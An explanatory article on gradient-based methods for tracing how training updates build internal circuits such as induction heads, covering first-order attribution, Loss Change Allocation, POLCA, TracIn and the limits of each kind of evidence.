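# Attributing Training Updates to Internal Circuits: Gradient-Based Methods and the Evidence Each Supports

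## What it means to trace a change in a circuit to a training update

A neural network computes its outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, which training sets in small steps. At each step, a training program takes a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the network predicts those examples badly. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. The optimiser, the rule for turning gradients into parameter changes, shifts the parameters a short distance in a direction that should lower the loss. This shift is a training update. Training a language model takes many thousands of updates, and most of them individually change hardly anything a user could notice.

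These updates produce parts with recognisable functions. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers trained networks, describes a network in terms of components and circuits. A component is a named part with its own parameters or activations (the intermediate values the network computes on a given input), such as an attention head, a neuron or a layer. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. Most work in the field starts from a finished network. Researchers who attribute training updates want to know which updates built the circuit, and which training examples in those updates pushed the parameters toward forming it.

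### Induction heads

The best-studied case is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. Once the text has contained A followed by B, the head raises the probability of B after the next A. Attention heads are part of the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A transformer processes text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and uses attention heads to move information between positions. Some of a head's parameters determine which earlier positions it draws on, and the rest determine what it copies from them.

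*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the mechanism in small models as a circuit of two heads in different layers. For example, an article might mention "Senator Okoro" in its first line and use the word "Senator" again later. At the position of "Okoro", a previous-token head in an earlier layer records that the preceding token was "Senator". When "Senator" appears again, the induction head attends to the position whose preceding token matches it, and copies the token there, "Okoro", as the prediction. One-layer models of the standard design never form induction heads, because an attention score depends only on the two positions it connects, so the match needs information that an earlier head has already supplied.

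In larger models, this mechanism could not be read off the parameters, so induction heads were defined by their behaviour. The test feeds each model a repeated random sequence of tokens and scores every head on whether it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and whether it makes that token more likely (copying). Random tokens rule out heads that rely on familiar word pairs. The scores form a continuum, though a clear subset of heads scores far above chance.

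Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers at successive points in training and found that induction heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage, their measure of this ability, grew from under 0.15 nats (a unit of log-probability) to about 0.4 and then stayed there. The training loss also shows a visible bump at this point. Their small models processed about a million tokens per step, so the window spans about 2,500 updates.

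The window did not appear to coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings. But all models that shared a dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether something in those particular batches set off the change or whether any similar text would have done so. Some small models trained on a different dataset, made up only of books, went through the same transition. This is some evidence for the second explanation, but it isn't conclusive.

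### Component, step and examples

A full explanation of such a head has to say which component changed, at which step, and because of which examples.

It can be hard to say which component an update changed. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) represent a component by its own subset of the network's parameters. This is a convenient working definition, but a head's behaviour can change even when its own parameters don't. For example, an induction head can start to work because an update to the previous-token head upstream gives it the right information. Chen and colleagues score only the target head's parameters and acknowledge that this leaves out the upstream route. They argue that adding up scores along the whole path would make the two effects impossible to separate.

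The step is also hard to identify because models are saved only occasionally during training. Olsson and colleagues saved their small models every 50 steps, but their full-scale models only 14 or 15 times, at intervals that doubled as training went on. These saved copies, called checkpoints, can place a change only within the interval between two of them. A sharp bend in a curve doesn't mean that one update was decisive.

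The optimiser applies a single update computed from the whole batch, so anyone tracing a change to individual examples has to divide that update among them.

*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a single large array with separate axes for training steps, parameters and training examples. The trained model's prediction is the sum of the array's entries, the untrained model's output and a term for weight decay (a pull on the parameters towards zero). Summing over the axes that are not of interest gives the contribution of each component, step or example. An approximate version of the array can be derived in one line of calculus.

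### The first-order formula

The researcher first chooses what to measure. A probe set is a fixed collection of inputs, which the model may or may not have trained on. A probe function F is a differentiable quantity computed on that set. For induction heads, a natural probe set is a collection of repeated random sequences, and F could be the model's loss on the second copy or the attention that one head gives to the correct earlier position.

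The same literature also uses "probe" to mean a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a network's activations to test whether a property can be decoded from them. A probe set involves no classifier and no claim about decodability. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its example. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer, but this doesn't show whether the layer computes the refusal.

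Write θₜ for the parameters before step t and θₜ₊₁ for the parameters after it. If the step is small, then

F(θₜ₊₁) − F(θₜ) ≈ ∇F(θₜ) · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)

Here ∇F is the gradient of the probe function, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The right-hand side uses the actual parameter change, so the formula holds for any optimiser. Because the formula is a sum over parameters, grouping its terms by component gives each component's share of the total. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used this split with the training loss as F to calculate how much each parameter and layer contributed to each rise or fall in the loss.

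Splitting by example takes one more fact, namely how the update came out of the batch. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η and a batch of b examples,

θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = −(η/b) Σ ∇ℓ(θₜ, z), summed over the examples z in the batch

where ℓ(θₜ, z) is the loss on example z and ∇ℓ(θₜ, z) is the per-example gradient. Putting this into the first formula gives the share of component k and example z in the change of F at step t:

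−(η/b) ∇ₖF(θₜ) · ∇ₖℓ(θₜ, z)

The subscript k restricts each gradient to the parameters of component k. If the components cover all the parameters without overlap, these shares add up to the first-order total. A negative share means training on the example lowered F through that component, which is an improvement when F is a loss.

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which splits the change in loss by training example and reverses the sign, so that a positive score marks an example that lowered the loss. They point out that the exact change in loss has no obvious division among the examples in a batch; the contributions add up only under the linear approximation. They also warn that the formula for the update must change with the optimiser. Optimisers with momentum, for instance, carry gradients from earlier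 batches into the present step. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) gives a first-order expression for one such optimiser, Adam.

Pruthi and colleagues tested the approximation on a small network that classified handwritten digits. They compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step for 100 test images and found a correlation of 0.978. A correlation would not reveal a constant factor of error, so a direct measure of the error is more informative. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on the language model GPT-2, the first-order estimate for a single step was generally within 10 per cent of the true change. Both tests used ordinary prediction loss. A probe function tied to one head may well curve more sharply in the middle of an abrupt transition, and errors of a few per cent can accumulate over thousands of steps.

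### A worked example

Suppose a network has two components, a and b, with one parameter each. At the current parameters, the gradient of the probe loss is (−2, 0.5), so raising a would lower the probe loss quickly and raising b would increase it slowly. The batch has two examples, with gradients (−1, 0.4) and (0.2, 1.0), and the learning rate is 0.1.

The average of the two gradients is (−0.4, 0.7). Multiplied by −0.1, it gives the update (0.04, −0.07). The formula then puts the change in the probe loss at −2 × 0.04 + 0.5 × (−0.07) = −0.115. Splitting the same sum by component and by example gives:

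| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Both examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component a | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Component b | −0.01 | −0.025 | −0.035 |
| Both components | −0.11 | −0.005 | −0.115 |

Component b moved almost twice as far as component a, but a accounts for about 70 per cent of the improvement because the probe loss is more sensitive to it. Distance moved is therefore a poor guide to contribution, and so is gradient length. The two per-example gradients are nearly equal in length (1.08 and 1.02), but their contributions differ by a factor of 22. Example 2 raised the probe loss through a and lowered it through b. These effects nearly cancel, so a researcher who kept only the totals would miss them.

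### Three claims of rising strength

It is easy to claim more than such a table supports. The weakest claim is that, at this step of this run, example 1 contributed −0.10 to the change in F through component a. A stronger claim is that the new behaviour depends on component a and would disappear if somebody reset or removed that component. An even stronger claim is that the model would not have come to behave this way if example 1 had been missing from the training data.

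Crediting a component with a change in loss does not establish that the component carries the change, because the credit depends on the order in which components change. Suppose the probe loss is F = −ab, so that it falls only if both components are in place, roughly as the previous-token head and the induction head depend on each other. Both components start at zero, and a grows to 1 first, for some unrelated reason. Because b is still zero, F does not change and a gets no credit. Then b grows to 1, F drops to −1, and all the credit goes to b. Yet setting either component back to zero would undo the entire drop. Lan and colleagues illustrate their method with a related two-parameter case, in which both parameters move but one gets all the credit because only its gradient entry is nonzero.

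Lan and colleagues also found this problem in real networks. In ten training runs of a 20-layer ResNet image classifier, the first and last layers on balance raised the training loss, while all the others lowered it. Freezing the first layer at its random starting values stopped it from raising the loss, but the network did no better because the other layers, especially the neighbouring ones, then lowered the loss by less. Freezing the last layer did improve the result. A layer's measured contribution to the loss was therefore not enough to predict whether freezing it would help.

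Showing that a component is responsible for a behaviour therefore requires intervening on that component. Olsson and colleagues describe the shared timing of induction heads and in-context learning as correlational evidence. Their strongest evidence comes from ablation, which means removing heads from a trained model. In small attention-only models, this eliminated almost all in-context learning. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, so they made weaker claims about them.

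Ablation also depends on assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that a measured effect of an intervention supports a causal story only under conditions that researchers seldom state. For activation patching, which overwrites a component's activations while the model runs, they list three conditions: the chosen components must cover all the causal pathways, the overwriting must not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the metric must reflect the property of interest. They audited ten interpretability papers and found no section dedicated to such assumptions. However, the ten papers were hand-picked and coded by one person, and the coders of a follow-up on thirty papers used only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can hardly show what the main texts contain. Lin and Liu themselves say that the case for stating assumptions rests more on the logic than on the counts.

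Even in the small example, the contributions in the table don't establish what would happen with other data. Example 2 contributes only −0.005, yet removing it from the batch increases the fall in probe loss from 0.115 to 0.22, because the optimiser averages over the batch and the update becomes (0.1, −0.04). If the experimenter instead sets example 2's gradient to zero and still divides by two, the loss falls by 0.11. The effect of removing example 2 therefore depends on how it is removed, even after a single step. Over a long run the difference compounds, because every later gradient is computed at different parameters.

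Pruthi and colleagues note that when a training set contains near-copies of an example, deleting one copy is likely to change nothing, although the copies together are influential. They take this as a reason to prefer tracing over deletion, but the choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to stop a circuit from forming by filtering out a passage needs to know what deletion does, however much of the change tracing attributes to that passage.

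For induction heads, the redundancy appears to be very large. Chen and colleagues trained small Pythia models (public language models with available training data and checkpoints) and masked the gradients of a random 95 per cent of the training samples in the window where the heads emerge. The induction scores still rose appreciably. Any method of dividing credit for the ordinary run would, on average, give those samples about 95 per cent of the credit for that window. Chen and colleagues say their own attribution scores "do not inherently imply causality", and they test them by retraining with chosen samples removed or repeated.

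Retraining on many subsets of the data is also limited, because it measures an example's average contribution to the models a training procedure might produce. It cannot distinguish two models that came from the same procedure with different random starting points, and a developer usually wants to know about the one model that exists. Wang and colleagues contrast retraining with their own method, a "contribution accountant" that sums per-example shares over the steps of one run. Showing what other data would have produced is harder than this accounting, but it does not show what each example contributed to a particular run.

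Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims using a three-rung ladder from causal inference. Association means that A occurs together with B. Intervention means that changing A changes B. Counterfactual means that changing A would have changed B in this particular case. Evidence for a claim on one rung does not justify a claim on the next. An accounting does not fit neatly on any rung. It is more than a correlation because it divides up a change that is known to have occurred, but it does not show what would happen if anything were changed. Ablation is an intervention on the finished model, and retraining is an intervention on the data. Retraining provides evidence about a particular run only to the extent that the experimenter repeats that run's random seeds and data order, as Chen and colleagues did. Influence functions aim to estimate the effect of changed data without retraining,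 by using gradients and curvature to estimate what would happen if one example had slightly more weight.

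## Measuring updates with gradients on a fixed probe set

The first-order formula multiplies the gradient of a probe function by the parameter change the optimiser made. The most direct way to use it is to fix one set of inputs and compute the gradient on that set at every training step. Loss Change Allocation (LCA), introduced by Lan and colleagues in 2019, does this with the whole training set as the probe set and the training loss as the probe function. The optimiser still updates the parameters using small batches, but LCA uses the full training set to estimate whether each update lowered the loss.

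### Loss Change Allocation

LCA starts from an exact identity. Write L(θ) for the loss on the whole training set, θ₀ for the parameters before training and θ_T for the parameters after it. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

L(θ_T) − L(θ₀) = ∫ ∇L(θ) · dθ

where the integral runs along a path from θ₀ to θ_T. In effect, it cuts the path into tiny stretches, multiplies each stretch by the slope of the loss there, and adds up the results. Like the first-order formula, the integral splits into one piece per parameter, and the pieces add up to the total change in loss.

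Every path between the same two end points gives the same total, but the split among parameters depends on the path. With the probe loss F = −ab from the previous section, b gets all the credit if a grows from 0 to 1 before b does, but each gets half if they grow together in a straight line. Lan and colleagues follow the path the optimiser took, so their split describes the actual run. However, the optimiser moves in discrete steps, and LCA uses a straight line between them by convention.

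For a single step, the simplest approximation is the first-order formula, which uses the slope at the starting point. For one parameter it gives

Aₜ,ᵢ = ∇ᵢL(θₜ) × (θₜ₊₁,ᵢ − θₜ,ᵢ)

Here i labels the parameter. The values form a table with a row for every step and a column for every parameter. A negative entry means that the movement of parameter i lowered the training loss ("helped"), and a positive entry means that it raised the loss ("hurt"). A researcher can sum the entries over any layer, neuron or stretch of training.

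The starting slope is a poor guide when a step crosses a valley. Suppose the loss is θ² and a step takes θ from 1 to −0.8. The loss falls from 1 to 0.64, a change of −0.36. The slope at the start is 2, so the simple formula predicts 2 × (−1.8) = −3.6, ten times too much, because it misses the climb up the far side. LCA corrects for this with Simpson's rule, which replaces the starting gradient with a weighted average of the gradients at the start, middle and end of the step:

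(1/6) × [∇L(start) + 4∇L(middle) + ∇L(end)]

In the example, the three slopes are 2, 0.2 and −1.6. Their weighted average is 0.2, and 0.2 × (−1.8) is exactly −0.36. On a real loss surface the rule is approximate, so Lan and colleagues kept halving the intervals between gradient measurements until the error in the loss change was below 0.001 at each step. They also required the accumulated error at the end of training to be below 1 per cent.

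In all nine of their combinations of network and optimiser, the simple formula overstated the total fall in loss, by between 75 per cent and about 4,250 per cent. For the 20-layer ResNet of the previous section, trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, it gave a fall nearly 13 times the real one. With Simpson's rule, the error was under 0.3 per cent in every case. The single-step accuracy that other researchers measured on GPT-2 therefore may not hold for a sum over thousands of steps in another network. These error figures also apply only to the total. Two components could have errors of opposite sign that cancel in the sum, so a small total error does not show that each component's share is accurate.

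Lan and colleagues applied the method to small classifiers of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and photographs (CIFAR-10). Leaving out parameters with no effect, they found that between 50 and 58 per cent of parameters helped at an average step, with 50.7 per cent for the ResNet trained with SGD. Individual parameters also alternated between helping and hurting, each helping in about half of the steps, partly because their values oscillated. A weight in the ResNet reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average, and momentum often carried it past a local minimum in the loss before it turned back. The entry for one parameter at one step is therefore nearly as likely to be positive as negative, and LCA is informative only when summed over many parameters or many steps.

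### What happened when layers were frozen

The ResNet's first and last layers raised the loss on balance (p < 0.0001 for both), which might suggest that the network would have done better without training them. If a layer's score were the effect of training it, then for a layer with a score of +0.1, freezing the weights at their random starting values would lower the final loss by 0.1.

Freezing brought a gain only for the last layer. The first layer helped for a few hundred steps and then increasingly hurt, so Lan and colleagues also tried training it to its best point and freezing it there. The layer then had a negative score, as intended, but the other layers' scores worsened by enough to cancel the improvement. These results make it even harder to read the scores as removable effects.

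Freezing the last layer helped less than expected from its score, because neighbouring layers then contributed less. In AllCNN, another CIFAR classifier, the last layer also had a positive score, but freezing it made the final loss worse. Freezing a layer with a positive score therefore made no difference in one case, helped in another and did harm in a third.

This is because LCA multiplies a layer's movement by gradients at the parameter values the whole network reached while that layer was moving. Freezing the layer changes the gradients that all the other layers receive from the next step on, so they follow a different path and their scores change too. The layer's score measures what its movement did in the original run, which may differ from the effect of freezing it.

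A further experiment showed that the sign of a score can depend on the optimiser's timing. With momentum of 0.9, an update uses gradient information that is about nine steps old on average. Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer hurt because it lagged behind the others, so they reduced only that layer's momentum, in stages. The layer moved from hurting to helping almost in proportion to the reduction in delay, and its neighbours eventually began to hurt. The layer had the same function in the network throughout, so a positive score alone does not show that the network has no use for what a layer learns.

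LCA also requires a gradient over the entire training set at every step. For the ResNet, which has only about 273,000 parameters, this took 18 to 20 seconds per step on one GPU. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, made the method practical for a translation transformer by using a new random batch as the probe set at each step and averaging scores over 15 steps. Training then took about twice as long as usual. On 10,000 sentences, where they could also run the full calculation, the two versions ranked the network's parts in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.905, where 1 is perfect agreement).

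Zhu and colleagues found that the last layers of the encoder (which processes the source sentence) and decoder (which generates the translation) contributed most, and the word embeddings very little. But their formula averages over the parameters in each group, so a very large group can have a small score and still contribute a lot in total. They also used the uncorrected first-order formula. Their results are better evidence for how the parts rank than for how much each one contributes.

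### Directions instead of parameters

A skill may depend on a coordinated change in thousands of parameters, each contributing too little to notice, rather than on individual parameters or layers. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) adapts LCA to look for such changes. Its method, Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), measures movement along arbitrary directions in parameter space and scores each example separately.

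A direction b is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, scaled to length 1. For an example x, the first-order share of direction b between two checkpoints is

[b · ∇ℓ(θₜ, x)] × [b · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)]

The first factor is the rate at which the loss on x changes as the parameters move along b, and the second is how far they moved along b. If b has a 1 for one parameter and a 0 for every other, the formula reduces to LCA's.

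The examples come from a validation set, so each x is its own small probe set. POLCA can therefore show which measured examples benefited from a movement, but not which training examples caused it. A direction may also run through every layer, so it is not the same thing as a component.

Kangaslahti and colleagues chose their directions from the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. These are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. At regular intervals during training, they took the leading eigenvector, removed any part that earlier choices covered, and added the rest to the set. They then dropped directions along which the average loss rose over the run, since these were likely to reflect oscillation.

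Because the method seeks out sharp curvature, it adds a second-order term to the share:

(λ/2) × [b · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)]²

where λ is the curvature of the example's loss along b. Computing λ separately for every example would be too expensive. POLCA instead takes the curvature for the whole dataset and scales it by how much the example's gradient along b changed, relative to the dataset's. This assumes that the example and the dataset share the same directions of sharp curvature, which Kangaslahti and colleagues say is unlikely to be correct. Fortunately, the term made little difference in their experiments.

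The shares also lack LCA's guarantee of accounting for the whole change in loss. Fifty directions cannot span a space of nine million parameters, so the shares leave out any change in loss from movement outside those directions.

In its last stage, POLCA clusters the examples. For each example and direction, it adds up the shares over time to give a curve, which Kangaslahti and colleagues call the projected loss. It then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes, working on each direction separately, so one example can belong to several groups. Examples that improve along the same direction at the same time may depend on the same newly learned skill.

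To test this idea on a task with known skills, they trained a three-layer transformer to add pairs of three-digit numbers. Some output digits depend on a carry. In 47 + 38, for example, the tens digit is 8 rather than 7 because 7 + 8 carries a 1. They tracked 5,000 output digits through training and compared how pure a "carry" cluster each method could find. Two random digits add up to 10 or more in 45 per cent of cases, so a purity near one half is little better than chance. They also counted clusters with a hidden breakthrough, meaning that the cluster's curve bent most sharply after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off.

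| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Share of clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss of each digit | 0.514 | 0 |
| LCA on 50 large parameters | 0.792 | 0.019 |
| POLCA, random directions | 0.902 | 0.031 |
| POLCA, Hessian directions from shuffled checkpoints | 0.856 | 0.304 |
| POLCA, standard | 0.973 | 0.355 |

Ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position but missed carrying. POLCA found it, and its best cluster was 97 per cent carries. Random directions reached 90 per cent without using any information about curvature, so most of the gain in purity seems to come from splitting the loss by direction, whichever directions are used, and from having many sets of clusters from which to pick the best. Hessian directions matter much more for finding the hidden breakthroughs, since random directions found almost none.

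Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 validation tokens along 30 directions. They dropped four directions that raised the average loss. Of the 26 left, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label, based on the parts of speech of the token and the three tokens before it. One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. When they clustered the ordinary loss instead, they found only the continuation of nouns that span several tokens.

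This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic result because there was no known list of skills to recover, people refined the labels by hand after looking at the clusters, and the comparison with random directions covered only arithmetic. Both experiments support the claim that movement along a certain direction lowered the loss for a recognisable group of examples at a certain point in training. To show that a model's ability to carry digits depends on that movement, someone would have to reverse it and see whether carrying fails.

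### A gradient without an update

LCA and POLCA both multiply a probe gradient by a movement that occurred, while many other methods use the gradient alone. A large gradient for a component means that the probe function would respond strongly if the component's parameters moved, not that training moved them. If the optimiser left them in place, the component contributed nothing, however large its gradient. A component with a modest gradient may have contributed a great deal if its parameters moved steadily for a thousand steps.

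Gradient size also depends on arbitrary choices of scale. In a network with ReLU units (which pass positive values and block negative ones), doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's can leave every output unchanged. Lan and colleagues point out that this rescaling still changes each layer's Fisher information, a common measure of sensitivity based on squared gradients.

They also found a difference between the gradient and the product in their training runs. For each layer of a three-layer digit classifier, they marked the 20 steps at which the layer's movement lowered the loss most. All three layers shared 12 of those steps, far more than chance would produce. Peaks in the gradients alone showed a clearly different pattern, so the gradient would have been a poor guide to when the layers learned.

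*Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) compares gradients with later movement more directly during fine-tuning. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a trained model's weights and learns a small correction to them, the product of two matrices, B and A. A stayed fixed at random values, and B started at zero. Sehanobish and Lovering wanted to know which entries of B are worth training if a budget allows only a few thousand of them.

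Before training began, they ran about 50 examples forward and backward through the model and scored every entry by either the size of its average gradient or its average squared gradient. They called the highest-scoring entries a "circuit", but noted that they did not mean a connected computation, as the word usually does. Neither score uses any training update, so both measure sensitivity at the starting point.

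Sehanobish and Lovering then compared how much training changed these entries of B with how much it changed an equal number of random ones. Under supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers, the average squared change in the selected entries was only 0.24 to 0.46 times that in the random ones. Under GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same question, it was 1.35 to 2.05 times as large. Taking square roots gives the typical distance moved, which was roughly half to two-thirds that of the random entries under supervised fine-tuning and 1.2 to 1.4 times that under GRPO.

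Entries with high initial gradients thus moved less in supervised fine-tuning and more in the other kind of training. Sehanobish and Lovering explain the supervised result by suggesting that gradients are so consistent from step to step that any subset of entries accumulates a comparable change. However, this would predict a ratio near 1, and the measured ratios are well below that. The loss may instead curve sharply along the high-gradient entries, so that small changes to them achieve most of the available reduction in loss. The movement figures also don't show that these entries contributed less to learning, since the distance an entry moves doesn't reliably indicate its contribution. Measuring contribution would require the product of gradient and parameter change at each step, as in LCA.

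The scores were useful for choosing which entries to train. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 64.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when GRPO updated only 10,000 entries with high average gradients. With 10,000 random entries, it scored 9.8 per cent, about the same as before training. In supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, the choice of entries made little difference.

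Sehanobish and Lovering also reset entries in fully trained adapters to zero, which undoes those entries' training because B began at zero. Accuracy fell faster when they removed high-scoring entries than when they removed random ones, with a gap of up to 12.2 percentage points. They used gradient scores to choose where to intervene, but the interventions provide the evidence for claims about which entries can carry learning and which ones the finished adapter relies on.

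Circuit discovery from the gradients of a finished model has the same limit. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rank attention heads by a method called Spectral Circuit Analysis. For a given task, they take 100 prompts, write five paraphrases of each, and average the parameter gradients over each prompt's paraphrases. Within each layer, they find the few directions that account for 95 per cent of the variation among these averages. A head ranks highly if it has a large share of those directions and the gradients in its layer consistently point the same way.

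Zhang and colleagues tested the rankings by activation patching. They replaced the top heads' activations with those from altered prompts and measured how much of the behaviour disappeared. On GPT-2 Small, their rankings did about as well as established methods that need carefully matched pairs of prompts. For one well-studied task, working out which person in a sentence receives an object, all ten of their top-ranked heads belonged to the 26-head circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. Ranking heads by gradient size alone did about as well as ranking them at random.

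Even a successful ranking of this kind describes only one checkpoint. The calculation includes no training update, although its use of gradients with respect to parameters can make it seem to measure learning. Two models with identical parameters would get identical rankings even if their training histories had nothing in common.

### Choosing the probe set

Multiplying by the real update solves that problem, but the result still depends on the probe set. In the two-component example of the previous section, the update (0.04, −0.07) lowered the probe loss by 0.115, mostly through component a. Suppose a second probe set has the gradient (1.0, 0.5). The same update changes the loss on this set by 1.0 × 0.04 + 0.5 × (−0.07) = +0.005. Component a, which accounted for most of the first improvement, raises this loss by 0.04, and component b lowers it by 0.035.

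Induction heads could easily produce such a reversal. An update that strengthens copying lowers the loss on repeated random sequences, but it may raise the loss on passages where a word reappears and is followed by something new. Kangaslahti and colleagues observed something similar in their Wikipedia model. Along one direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the preceding noun moved opposite to the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list.

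Gradient scores computed without an update also depend on the probe set. Sehanobish and Lovering found that ten examples from one dataset recovered over 90 per cent of the entries selected using a hundred. But when they switched between GSM8K and MATH, both sets of mathematics problems, only about 30 per cent of the top 10,000 entries stayed the same. This overlap is far above chance (about 0.05 per cent), so the datasets share some structure, but most of the selected entries depended on the dataset. Stability under resampling from one dataset is therefore weak evidence of stability across datasets.

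The wording of prompts can also affect the gradients. Zhang and colleagues compared the distance between gradients for paraphrases of one prompt with the distance between averaged gradients for different prompts. Paraphrasing had 13 per cent as much effect as changing the prompt on a subject–verb agreement task, but 81 per cent as much on a task about the colours of objects. Gradients from a probe set with a single wording could therefore easily reflect the wording more than the task.

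A good probe set therefore needs held-out variants. For induction heads, these could use different tokens, sequence lengths and distances between the two copies, and include some natural text with repeated names. If a head receives credit on only one variant, the claim should be limited to that variant. Results don't always vary, though. Zhu and colleagues calculated their scores on both training and test sentences and found that each layer's contribution was similar on the two sets.

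The probe set should also be separate from the training batch. Under plain gradient descent, the optimiser moves every parameter against its gradient on the batch. If the researcher scores that movement with the same gradient, each parameter's first-order share is minus the learning rate times its gradient squared, which is never positive. Every parameter with a nonzero gradient would appear to help, whereas Lan and colleagues found using LCA that only 50 to 58 per cent did. They criticise an earlier per-parameter measure for overestimating contributions in this way.

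An update may lower the loss on repeated random sequences merely because the model has learned how often each token occurs. To correct for this, a researcher could build a matched control set of sequences with the same length, drawn from the same tokens, but without repetition. The probe function is then the loss on the repeated sequences minus the loss on the controls. Because gradients also subtract, each component's contribution to this difference is its contribution on the repeated sequences minus its contribution on the controls. General improvements that affect both sets equally cancel out. Random components or directions are another useful control. For POLCA, they showed that a seemingly impressive purity of 90 per cent did not require specially chosen directions.

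These precautions lose much of their value if the researcher chooses the probe set after seeing which one gives the clearest result. Ten candidate probe sets and a model with 144 attention heads produce 1,440 scores, and a few will look striking by chance. Other choices in the analysis carry the same risk. Kangaslahti and colleagues tried several ways of constructing directions, kept the one that performed best on arithmetic, and then reported its purity on the same task. They also took their clustering settings from that task. It would be safer to fix the probe set, the controls and the scoring method on one training run, then report the result from a second run with a different random seed.

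## Splitting recorded updates among the examples in the actual batches

LCA can show which component's changes produced an improvement, but not which training examples caused those changes. To find that out, a researcher has to know what went into each update and divide the update among the examples in its batch.

### What has to be recorded

Calculating an example's first-order share of an update in a real run requires the data order, which shows what was in each batch, the learning rate, which usually changes on a schedule, and the example's gradient at the parameters the model had at that step. A gradient from another step is only a substitute, because the same passage can have a large gradient early in training and almost none once the model predicts it well.

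Ordinary training code computes the average gradient for the batch, not a separate gradient for each example. A researcher can compute and save the individual gradients during training, or compute them later by repeating the run with the same starting point, data order and random seeds. The researcher also needs to record anything else that alters the update. For example, many training programs clip gradients, which means they shrink the batch gradient when its length exceeds a limit, and this scales every example's share by the same factor. If the optimiser carries information over from earlier steps, the researcher must save or reproduce that state too.

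Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, call any mismatch between the attribution formula and the real training procedure "config-level error". They consider the batches, the data order and the learning-rate schedule easy to match by replaying the training log. The optimiser is harder to match, and most methods have assumed a simpler one than the model was trained with.

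### TracIn and its checkpoint form

Pruthi and colleagues began with an idealised case in which every step uses a single example. The influence of a training example z on a measured example z′ is then

TracInIdeal(z, z′) = Σ [ℓ(θₜ, z′) − ℓ(θₜ₊₁, z′)], summed over the steps t that used z

This needs no gradients or approximation. Each step uses only one example, which gets credit for the whole change in the loss on z′, so the scores of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in that loss. But the researcher must choose z′ before training starts, and hardly anyone trains on one example at a time. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls the assumption of single-example batches and plain gradient descent unrealistic.

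The version for ordinary batches uses the first-order shares and still needs the parameters at every step. To avoid this, Pruthi and colleagues proposed a third version, TracInCP, which uses only saved checkpoints:

TracInCP(z, z′) = Σ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(θᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(θᵢ, z′), summed over the checkpoints i

Its derivation assumes that, between two checkpoints, training uses each example exactly once and the learning rate stays constant. An example's gradient at the next checkpoint then approximates its gradient at the step when training used that example.

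TracInCP is practical, but it does not use the actual batches. It gives a passage the same score whether the model trained on it in the first step after a checkpoint or the last step before the next one. It also ignores the other examples in the batch and the state of the optimiser. Language models often train on a passage only once, yet TracInCP gives that passage a term for every checkpoint, including those saved before the model had trained on it.

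Pruthi and colleagues regard ignoring the order as an improvement in one sense, because the order would differ in another run. That is reasonable if the goal is to learn which data are generally useful. They also note that TracInCP can score an example that was never in the training set, by estimating the influence it would have had if the model had visited it at each checkpoint. An example can therefore get a high score without having had any effect on the model.

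Their main test was finding wrong labels. They changed the labels on 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training photographs, trained a classifier, and ranked each photograph by its TracInCP influence on its own loss. The first 20 per cent of the ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled photographs, compared with less than half for two rival methods. However, weighting all the checkpoints equally, ignoring the learning rate, gave similar results. Because the test is insensitive to the learning rate, it can show that the scores are useful for cleaning data, but it is poor evidence that they correctly divide each update among the training examples.

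The choice of checkpoints also affected the scores. In the same experiment, an early checkpoint ranked more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while a later one ranked more mislabelled trucks there, probably because the model learned these classes at different times. On handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues could compute the shares at every step, and scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched those shares better than scores from the final one. Checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly worked better than evenly spaced ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, also warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

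The problem is most serious for abrupt changes. If checkpoints are far apart, an induction head may form entirely between two of them. TracInCP would then use gradients from a model that already has the head to explain how the head formed.

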